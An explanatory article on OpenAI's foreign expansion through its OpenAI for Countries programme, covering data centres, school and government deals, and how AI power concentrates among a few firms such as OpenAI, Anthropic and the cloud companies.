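# OpenAI's global expansion and the concentration of AI power among a few firms

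## What does it mean to say that a few firms hold AI power?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It belongs to a small group of firms, most of them in the United States and several in China, that build the world's most capable AI systems and sell them to governments, schools and businesses abroad. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). Many people describe this as a concentration of AI power. The phrase covers several claims, and someone can accept one and reject another.

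### Models, compute and weights

An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It contains a network of simple processing units whose connections vary in strength, and engineers call these strengths weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes over billions or trillions of examples. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computers to run them has the model.

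A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Developers first pre-train it on text, images and audio from across the internet, which takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it for use in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers, which takes less compute (the computing power used to train and run models) but more human labour. Running the finished model to answer a question, called inference, also requires chips, and newer models that reason step by step before answering use more compute per question. A developer's need for compute therefore continues after training and grows with its number of customers.

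A model such as GPT-5 also differs from a product such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and access to the web.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download, alter and run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take them back. Other developers keep the weights private and let customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can change the price, replace the model or cut a customer off. The best-known American models are closed in this way, while DeepSeek and Alibaba in China became known for open ones. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model is free of the developer's control but still has to obtain the chips to run it.

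### The AI stack and the firms on it

People in the industry call the chain of inputs and products behind AI the AI stack. From bottom to top, it consists of minerals and electric power, chips, the cloud (data centres whose owners rent out computing), models, and the applications that people use. A model developer buys from nearly every layer below its own. When OpenAI (2026) announced a funding round in March, it listed Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google as its cloud suppliers. It listed Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras as its sources of chips, along with its own chip, which it was developing with Broadcom. OpenAI still trained its models and ran most of its inference on Nvidia hardware.

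Nvidia designs the chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them. Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang, who had run the company since its founding, resigned in November 2026 and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are the largest owners of data centres, known as hyperscalers; some counts add Oracle. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has merged into his rocket company SpaceX. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI are among the leading Chinese developers. DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion in October, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

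These firms also own stakes in each other. The figures in the last column below come from Anthropic's share prospectus, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, from The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, from OpenAI's *Our structure*, and from Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

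| Firm | Models | Chips and data centres | Money in OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT series, ChatGPT | Rents most of its compute | |
| Anthropic | Claude | Rents most of its compute | |
| Google | Gemini | Own cloud; own chips (tensor processing units) | About $23bn in Anthropic by October 2026, with $20bn more committed |
| Amazon | Own models; resells Claude | Own cloud; own chips (Trainium) | About $18bn in Anthropic, up to $15bn more; $50bn pledged to OpenAI, $35bn of it conditional |
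| Microsoft | Own models; resells Claude | Own cloud | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; $1bn in Anthropic's November share sale |
| Nvidia | Mainly a supplier | Designs the leading AI chips | $30bn pledged to OpenAI; $10bn in Anthropic's November share sale |
| Meta | Own models, inside its social apps | Own data centres | |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok | Own data centres; sells capacity to Anthropic | |
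| Chinese developers | DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba), Doubao (ByteDance), Kimi (Moonshot AI) | Alibaba and ByteDance run their own clouds | |

Anthropic's prospectus calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Businesses can buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The cloud company keeps a fee. It can also see Anthropic's prices and could favour its own models, a risk that Anthropic disclosed to investors. The industry therefore looks more concentrated when these dependencies are considered than when only the firms selling frontier models are counted.

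### Market concentration, market power and power concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists measure it using each firm's share of sales, users or chips. They often square these percentage shares and add them up to get the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). A market with a single seller scores 10,000.

Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, worsen its terms or shut out rivals without losing its customers. Power concentration is a political term for a few people or organizations gaining the ability to decide matters for others without effective checks, such as courts, voters or regulators.

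Few firms sell frontier models to businesses, but their market power looks weak, at least for now. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win customers from Anthropic. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales only this year, partly because of a coding tool. A firm that could keep its customers whatever it charged would not need to cut prices. But OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, so its investors were in effect subsidizing its customers, and its prices are poor evidence of what will happen once those investors want their money back.

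Market power can also exist without power concentration. A town's only water company can raise its prices and lose few customers, but its directors do not rule the town if a regulator can cap those prices and a court can hear complaints. Large AI firms also face checks of this kind. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Anthropic sued. A judge in California ruled for the company, a judge in Washington sided with the government in a separate and narrower case, and both sides are appealing. Anthropic could not simply overrule the government, even though it was on its way to a trillion-dollar valuation, and the government had to defend its decision in court.

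Power can also become concentrated in a firm without a large market share. A developer could keep its most capable model for its own use, a practice known as internal deployment, and gain a great deal of influence while selling very little. Sales figures would not reflect that influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know least about internally deployed systems.

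### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and promised to share any patents with the world. Donors including Musk and Amazon's cloud business committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

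By March 2019 OpenAI had about 100 staff. Its leaders had found that the most impressive systems used the most compute, and OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars. It set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their stake. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares and made the company a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form that must also pursue a stated mission. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint its board.

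ChatGPT, released in late 2022, turned OpenAI from a laboratory into a mass-market business. The company reached $1 billion in revenue within a year of the launch, and by March 2026 it was taking in $2 billion a month. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), about 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Costs have also grown, and in 2025 OpenAI took in $13 billion and spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times figures reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

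At the end of November 2026, OpenAI had about $50 billion in annualised revenue, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its outlook for the quarter. The Wall Street Journal reported these figures in a story carried by Hindustan Times, and attributed the stall largely to a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2.

Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, up from $852 billion in March. That figure is the price new investors paid per share multiplied by the total number of shares, but the $11 billion that had arrived by November 6 bought less than 1% of the company. Nairametrics reported that OpenAI had first hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then lowered its targets.

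OpenAI's computing commitments come to about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be close to $190 billion a year, almost four times its present annualised revenue. Most of the money goes on other companies' hardware, and Sarah Friar, the finance chief, said OpenAI deliberately keeps a "light" balance sheet, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. So OpenAI is a large buyer of computing but does not own most of the infrastructure it uses. The clouds and chipmakers have come to rely on its orders, and a failure at OpenAI would quickly hurt them.

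### What annualised revenue does and does not show

In its simplest form, annualised revenue is one month's sales multiplied by twelve, so OpenAI's $2 billion a month in March 2026 becomes $24 billion. OpenAI's own version adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Both measure the current rate of sales, which for a growing business is well above the revenue it has actually received. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, but its actual revenue that year was $13 billion.

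The gap is even clearer at Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the company's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 at $35 billion. About $17 billion of that came in the last three months, which is an annual rate of $68 billion. Either figure fairly describes Anthropic's annual revenue as of that date.

A company may earn less over a year than its annualised revenue figure, because customers can cancel subscriptions or use less next month. The figure also leaves out costs and depends on what the company chooses to count. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI leaves them out, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*.

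This difference caused confusion about OpenAI's revenue in September 2026. Investors had adjusted OpenAI's figures to match Anthropic's method and arrived at $40 billion for August. OpenAI then told them that revenue had grown by 70%, and they applied that growth to their own $40 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. The result was $68 billion, which the press rounded to $70 billion, but the figure in OpenAI's documents was near $50 billion. Some of Anthropic's lead in annualised revenue therefore comes from the difference in accounting, though nobody outside the two companies can say how much.

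### Anthropic's flotation

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. On November 19, 2026, it became the first of the specialist frontier developers to list its shares on a stock exchange. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, about $2 billion of which went to existing shareholders. Most outlets called this the largest initial public offering ever. SpaceX's offering in June first raised about $75 billion, but an option to sell extra shares brought the total to $85.7 billion, as Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* pointed out, so the record depends on whether those extra shares are counted.

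The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Two of its suppliers were worth more that day, Microsoft at $3.8 trillion and Nvidia at $3.6 trillion, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's shares later fell below the offer price but had climbed to 45% above it by early December.

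Anthropic has more revenue than OpenAI and loses much less. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion and its operating loss was $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, compared with $10 billion and $10.9 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in long-term purchases and leases, mostly for compute, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half of that, roughly $450 billion, falls due through 2030, compared with OpenAI's commitments of $750 billion over about the same period.

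Alongside the public sale, seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC took the rest. Anthropic will spend the money on chips and cloud services that several of these companies supply, an arrangement critics call circular. The shares generally carry no votes, so any influence these companies have over Anthropic comes mainly from its need for their chips and data centres, and from the cloud marketplaces that bring in nearly half of its sales.

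## How is OpenAI expanding outside the United States?

OpenAI first reached users abroad by putting ChatGPT on the internet. Since May 2025 it has also approached foreign governments through a programme called OpenAI for Countries, which offers data centres, training, and software for schools and ministries. By December 2026, some of the agreements with governments had led to services that people used daily. Work on the data centres had progressed much less. OpenAI had given up renting space directly at one European site and paused its plans for another.

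### The offer of May 2025

The programme began as an extension of Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund MGX plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. After an AI summit in Paris in early 2025, several governments showed interest in a Stargate of their own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*. OpenAI (2025) responded with an offer in five parts:

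1. OpenAI would help a country build data centres on its own soil, so that sensitive data could stay there.
2. It would supply a ChatGPT adapted to the country's language and culture, for use in health care, education and public services.
3. It would keep developing security and safety controls for its models, including physical protection for the data centres.
4. OpenAI and local investors would together raise a fund for start-ups.
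5. The partner country would invest in expanding Stargate, and so in American leadership in AI.

Under the fifth point, money would also flow out of the partner country. OpenAI promised to coordinate the programme with the US government and aimed for ten projects in the first phase. It did not say who would own the data centres or how the partners would split the cost. Each deal since has had a different structure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*.

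### Eleven countries and the "capability overhang"

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), published in January, lists eleven partner countries. Six have plans for data centres: Argentina, Australia, Norway, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom. Estonia and Greece are bringing ChatGPT into schools. In Germany, the software company SAP and its subsidiary Delos are to offer OpenAI's models to government agencies through a cloud that meets German privacy rules. In Ireland and Italy, the work is mainly with start-ups and small firms. Some of the partners are companies, not governments. In Australia, for example, OpenAI signed its data-centre memorandum with the operator NEXTDC.

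In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to run the programme. He and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, pitched it to officials at the World Economic Forum in Davos the next month. By then OpenAI had expanded the programme to include education, health, skills training, cybersecurity, disaster response and start-up accelerators, any of which a government can take up without building a data centre.

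Osborne's pitch rested on what OpenAI calls the capability overhang, the gap between what AI tools can do and what people typically do with them. To measure it, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working through a problem before answering. On the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan, a subscriber at the 95th percentile consumed seven times as many as the median subscriber. Across more than 70 countries, users in the leading countries consumed three times as many per person as those in the lagging ones. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) concludes that a few countries could pull so far ahead that the others would struggle to catch up.

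The figures only weakly support that conclusion. Reasoning tokens measure how much reasoning the model did, which may have little to do with how useful the answer was. Heavy users of almost any product use it several times as much as the median user. To link deeper use to productivity, OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers. Those who used the advanced features reported saving more time, but they may differ from their colleagues in other ways. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* adds that OpenAI itself would benefit most from more use.

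OpenAI acknowledges a further problem with the country comparison. In a poor country, $20 a month is a larger share of income, so the people who pay it are probably unusually keen users. This may help explain why Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use. OpenAI also argues that its estimates are conservative because they leave out its most expensive plan and the programmers who connect to its models directly.

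### Data centres in Abu Dhabi, Norway and Britain

The UAE was the programme's first partner. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi whose first 200 megawatts were to start running in 2026. The UAE would also invest in Stargate sites in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. The project is the first phase of a campus with room for 5 gigawatts. At full load, this first phase would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do today, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

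The Emirati AI company G42 leads the consortium behind Stargate UAE, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners, and OpenAI is to be the first customer. In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister put the cost at more than $30 billion, 50% more than the first estimate, according to *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026). The minister seems to have meant the whole campus, but Reuters later gave $30 billion as the cost of the first gigawatt alone.

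In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was redesigning the campus in response (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The first phase would continue with better protection from air attack. The other 4 gigawatts would probably be split among several sites around the country, some of them underground. That would cost more, and splitting up the chips can slow the training of large models. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

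Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reported that the first chips had arrived by May 2026, when the UAE's ambassador in Washington promised the first 200 megawatts of capacity "very soon". In late October, The National still described that capacity as expected and said the first phase's progress was unclear.

OpenAI planned to build its first European site in Norway. In July 2025 it announced Stargate Norway, near the Arctic town of Narvik, with the data-centre developer Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker. They planned to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and to draw 230 megawatts of power at first and 520 later. OpenAI never closed the deal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. In April 2026 Nscale announced that Microsoft would rent more than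 30,000 chips at the site from 2027. OpenAI told ITPro that it was going ahead in Norway and would get its computing through Microsoft (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*).

Construction has continued, and the contractor expects to finish three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 megawatts in 2027. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports these plans and still lists OpenAI as a customer. Norway will get a large data centre, but Microsoft will hold the lease and decide how much of it OpenAI can use.

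In Britain, OpenAI paused Stargate UK on April 9, 2026, blaming energy prices and regulation. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports the Guardian's finding that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project. By October, OpenAI had not taken up the chips it had arranged for but said it was still exploring the project, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*. Microsoft has also reportedly pulled back, cancelling its contract for an Nscale site in Essex, where grid officials do not expect to supply power until the 2030s. Google has reportedly agreed to take capacity at a different Nscale site, in London.

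OpenAI can leave such projects cheaply because it rents its computing power. By April, it had also lowered its spending plans from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion by 2030, though its commitments have since reached about $750 billion.

Plans elsewhere are at an earlier stage. In January 2026 OpenAI still described its data centres in Argentina and in South Korea, where its partners are Samsung and SK, as future projects. NEXTDC plans a A$7 billion campus in Sydney where OpenAI's models could run. Japan was not among the eleven countries, although the Japanese technology investor SoftBank is a Stargate partner in the United States and Abu Dhabi. In India, a subsidiary of Tata Consultancy Services plans a 1-gigawatt campus in Hyderabad. An OpenAI executive joined a meeting about the campus by video, according to Asianet Newsable's *Telangana to get India's largest AI data centre*, but the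 developers have not named OpenAI as a tenant.

### Schools

OpenAI's agreements with schools need little construction and have moved faster. Estonia has put ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, into every secondary school. A public-private foundation called AI Leap runs the project with the education ministry. OpenAI (2026) counted more than 30,000 students, teachers and researchers in the first year, including those at public universities. In May, OpenAI (2026) reported over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers.

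In January 2026 OpenAI turned this work into a separate programme, Education for Countries. Estonia joined along with Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the UAE and the association of Italian university rectors. Singapore followed in May. Teachers usually get the software and training before secondary-school pupils start in small pilots.

OpenAI has published encouraging numbers from several members, but they mostly measure use. In Kazakhstan, more than 84,000 educators completed training, and 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about one a day each. In an early survey in Slovakia, more than nine in ten university educators said they were more productive, and they estimated saving around five hours a week. None of these figures measure whether pupils learn more. The University of Tartu and Stanford University are studying that question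 with OpenAI among 20,000 Estonian students, and OpenAI has promised to publish the findings.

### Abu Dhabi's permits and oilfields

On November 2, 2026, Sam Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. Under one, which covers government work, officials convert selected regulations into a format that AI systems can read. When someone applies for a permit, the system checks the application against the rules and links each finding to the relevant regulation, and an official makes the decision. The models run on chips inside the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). Abu Dhabi's stated goal is the world's first "fully AI-native government", but so far it has one pilot, for food imports, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*.

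The state oil company, ADNOC, signed a second agreement with OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42. ADNOC will start with two groups of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. One group will combine decades of data from thousands of wells to draft oilfield plans in hours instead of months, and the other will analyse the supply, demand and price of crude oil. ADNOC had already given ChatGPT to more than 40,000 employees, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026).

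The state investor Mubadala will use OpenAI's models to look for investments and assess their risks. The fourth agreement commits OpenAI and Inception42 to promoting AI in government, business and education for five years, as The National's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026) reported. The official announcement did not give the value of the contracts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi* (2026).

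### Chile's memorandum

Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a memorandum of understanding with Altman on November 17, 2026. It covers the use of AI in the ministry's administration, training for civil servants and help for start-ups. OpenAI says the memorandum includes no commitment to invest or purchase, and that the two sides will agree on specific activities separately. The Chilean government describes it as non-binding and non-exclusive.

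A committee of ministry and OpenAI staff will meet monthly at first. It will choose which agencies take part and what they use AI for, and it will judge success by time saved, quality of service and users' satisfaction, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026). The first phase is free. Agencies that then want their own projects will have to pay for them, El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026) reported.

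Gael Yeomans, a deputy who leads the opposition party Frente Amplio, objected that a supplier would help define the state's needs before any tender. The government had not published its memorandum with OpenAI, and Chile has delayed its new data-protection law until December 2027. The government replied that the training would use no personal information about citizens and no confidential state databases, according to Infobae's *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026). That answers the worry about data during the training. Yeomans's objection about procurement still stands, because the memorandum can give OpenAI an advantage when agencies start buying, even though it doesn't commit Chile to buy anything.

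Lincolao called Chile the first Latin American country to work directly with OpenAI. OpenAI had already listed Argentina as a partner in January, so whether the claim is true depends on what counts as working directly.

### The main agreements compared

Liberal.gr's *Μνημόνιο συνεργασίας OpenAI* describes the memorandum with OpenAI that Greece's prime minister signed in September 2025. *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes Singapore's agreement with the company.

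| Country and date | Type | Who builds, owns or runs it | Who pays | What is binding | State of the project by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, May 2025 | Data centre | G42 leads, with American and Japanese partners | The consortium; about $30bn | Signed agreement; full terms not public | Under construction; first 200 MW still awaited in late October |
| UAE (Abu Dhabi), November 2026 | Government and state companies | Abu Dhabi bodies, Inception42 and OpenAI | Sums not public | Four signed agreements, one lasting five years | Food-import pilot; ChatGPT for ADNOC staff |
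| Norway, July 2025 | Data centre | Nscale | Microsoft rents the chips | OpenAI has no direct lease | Under construction; 100 MW of buildings due in 2027 |
| UK, September 2025 | Data centre | Nscale | OpenAI was to rent chips | OpenAI did not take up the chips | Paused since April |
| Australia, by January 2026 | Data centre and training | NEXTDC | NEXTDC develops the A$7bn campus | Memorandum | Data centre planned |
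| Estonia, 2025 | Schools | AI Leap and the education ministry | OpenAI's announcements give no price | Terms not in OpenAI's announcements | In every secondary school |
| Greece, September 2025 | Schools and start-ups | Greek ministries and OpenAI | OpenAI gives start-ups credits | Memorandum | School pilots; 21 start-ups chosen |
| Singapore, May 2026 | AI laboratory, schools and training | OpenAI and the government | OpenAI, over S$300m | Memorandum with a spending pledge | Partnership launched; school projects begun |
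| Chile, November 2026 | Government training | Science ministry and OpenAI | First phase free; agencies pay later | No commitment to invest or buy | Signed; projects still to choose |

### Users, offices and the location of data

OpenAI often has millions of users in a country before it signs an agreement with the government. ChatGPT has more than 100 million users in India, about a tenth of its total, according to Mint's *The great compute buildout*. Much of the computing behind India's digital services takes place abroad. In January 2026 OpenAI counted more than 25 million monthly users in South Korea, 20 million in the UK, 6 million in Italy and 3.5 million in the UAE. These figures are hard to compare because OpenAI did not always state whether they were weekly or monthly.

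OpenAI has its European headquarters in Dublin and is opening a laboratory in Singapore. In August 2026 it launched a business operation in Brazil, where its customers include the banks Itaú and Nubank, according to BrazilCham's *OpenAI lays groundwork to compete in Brazil* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding our presence in Brazil* describes a memorandum the company has signed with the city of São Paulo. Price limits how far paid plans can spread, since $20 a month is much harder to afford on an Indian or Pakistani income than on an American one.

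Governments and banks often want data residency, meaning that a supplier stores or processes their data inside the country. OpenAI offers this for inference in the UAE, and the German and Australian plans include similar commitments. Local processing can satisfy a privacy law, but OpenAI still controls the model.

### What OpenAI gains

Some of the agreements bring OpenAI customers immediately, as with ADNOC's 40,000 employees. Others may bring them later, as OpenAI presumably hopes will happen in Chile. In Singapore, OpenAI has itself promised to spend money. Few contract values are public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of OpenAI's revenue comes from the programme.

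Electricity matters at least as much in the Gulf. OpenAI's talks with the UAE began in 2023 with the question of where OpenAI would find enough chips and energy, its regional policy lead, Rod Solaimani, told the state news agency WAM (2026). Altman said in Abu Dhabi that the physical world would account for most of the cost of AI. US rules from July 2026 let OpenAI import chips for its UAE projects without an export licence, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

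While Altman was signing the November agreements, OpenAI was also seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state investors, including MGX, which already owned shares in the company. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were discussing a round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The UAE is now a customer, a landlord and a shareholder of OpenAI, and it would lose in all three roles if the company failed, though the timing does not show that one deal depended on the other.

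Political support is harder to measure. The agreements let OpenAI present itself in Washington as a way to extend American influence, and the US Commerce Department's AI export programme is backing the Chilean partnership. They also give ministers abroad a reason to praise the company. Lincolao, for example, described OpenAI as being at the forefront of the most important technological revolution in history.

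### "Democratic AI" and the UAE

OpenAI says the programme's purpose is to spread "democratic AI". It said this meant, for example, that people should be free to choose how they use and direct AI, governments should not use it to amass control, and companies should compete in a free market. It argued that this would "discourage the concentration of power" and presented the programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI. Later that month it announced its first partner, the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies.

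The UAE partnership fits the second principle badly. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. G42 is building the data centre, and its subsidiary is a party to three of the four November agreements. OpenAI's models will therefore reach the state oil company, a state investor and many public bodies through a company he controls. The permit system does have safeguards. It checks food imports, which is very different from surveillance, and linking each finding to a regulation could make arbitrary decisions harder, but the officials who oversee the system work for the same government.

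OpenAI's competition in the UAE comes mainly from other American companies. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have the same licence-free status for their projects there, and MGX has invested in Anthropic and xAI as well as OpenAI. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. This deal does not make the Emirati government any more accountable to the people it governs, though OpenAI's defenders could point out that the United States has a reason to want it, because the UAE would otherwise have bought more from China.

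On people's freedom to direct AI, Scott Timcke of the University of Johannesburg told The Christian Science Monitor (*Can AI be 'democratic'?*) that OpenAI wanted as many users as possible but did not seem to be thinking about public participation in design or decisions. An Emirati with a ChatGPT account has a useful tool but no say over the model or how the state uses it. The "democratic AI" claim is easier to defend in Estonia, where an elected government oversees the school project and university researchers are measuring its effects on pupils.

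## How are other American, European and Chinese developers expanding abroad?

OpenAI's rivals rely less on agreements with governments. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and makes nearly half its sales through other companies' cloud services. Google and Microsoft build data centres abroad and add AI to software their customers already have, while Meta puts an assistant into its social apps. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a user in Nairobi or Jakarta can use the models without a contract with the developer.

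### Anthropic's offices and memoranda

Anthropic had many users abroad before it had many offices there. In September 2025 nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Yet American customers brought in nearly two-thirds of that year's sales, as Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported. Both figures can be true because chatbot subscriptions earned only $789 million of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 revenue. The rest came from customers who pay by usage. Anthropic needed foreign companies as customers to earn more abroad, and it has opened offices to win them.

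Anthropic's Asia-Pacific offices are in Tokyo, Bengaluru, Seoul, Sydney and Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic to set up fifth APAC office in Singapore* (2026). Its sixth European office opened in Milan in May 2026. The first staff there work on sales, marketing and technical support for clients such as the insurer Generali and the tyre maker Pirelli, and Anthropic plans to expand its London office from about 200 people to 800, according to CNA's *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office*. India is Claude's second-largest market. Anthropic spent six months improving its training data in ten Indian languages, and its annualised revenue there doubled between October 2025 and February 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Opens Bengaluru Office as India Becomes Key Growth Market*.

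Anthropic's memoranda with richer countries are mostly about testing models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed one with the Japan AI Safety Institute in Tokyo, Anthropic announced. The Korean memorandum, which Anthropic (2026) described in June, covers safety tests of its models in Korean and sharing information about cyber threats that use AI. According to Marketing-Interactive, Australia will also receive data from Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, and the company is considering investing in data centres there.

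Singapore signed a memorandum on AI safety with Anthropic in October 2026. They plan technical exchanges on evaluation, testing standards and incident response. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* that Anthropic attached no sum of money to the agreement, whereas OpenAI had promised Singapore more than S$300 million in May. The memorandum may still help Anthropic sell, because it brings the company's staff into regular contact with a government that is already a customer. By Anthropic's count, more than 1,500 engineers at GovTech, the state technology agency, use its programming tool, Claude Code.

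Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic looks more like one of OpenAI's. It runs for three years from February 2026 and covers health, education and the civil service. Anthropic supplies training and usage credits for government programmers, and the memorandum includes an earlier promise of 2,000 Claude Pro licences for teachers, according to iAfrica's *Anthropic and the Government of Rwanda Sign MOU for AI*.

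Anthropic has also started to look for computing power abroad. In April 2026 it advertised for specialists in data-centre contracts in London and Sydney, who would form its first such team outside the United States, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US*. Later in the year Volta, a start-up that leases AI computing, announced a six-year, $10 billion deal with an unnamed AI laboratory for capacity in Norway. People familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that the laboratory was Anthropic, which declined to comment, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic signs USD 10 billion deal with Volta Infra* (2026). If they are right, Anthropic has signed its own lease in Norway, where OpenAI decided to get capacity through Microsoft.

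### Sales through clouds and consultancies

A company that already has an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft can add Claude to its existing bill. Sales through these cloud companies have grown from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to nearly half, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. In 2025 the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar as their fee, according to a Reuters calculation in Business Standard.

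For that price Anthropic gets sales teams and data centres in countries where it has none of its own. Hanwha Solutions, a Korean energy and materials company, gives its staff Claude through Amazon's cloud because the service meets Hanwha's rules on keeping data in the region. Anthropic owns little infrastructure, so it could not easily have offered that itself.

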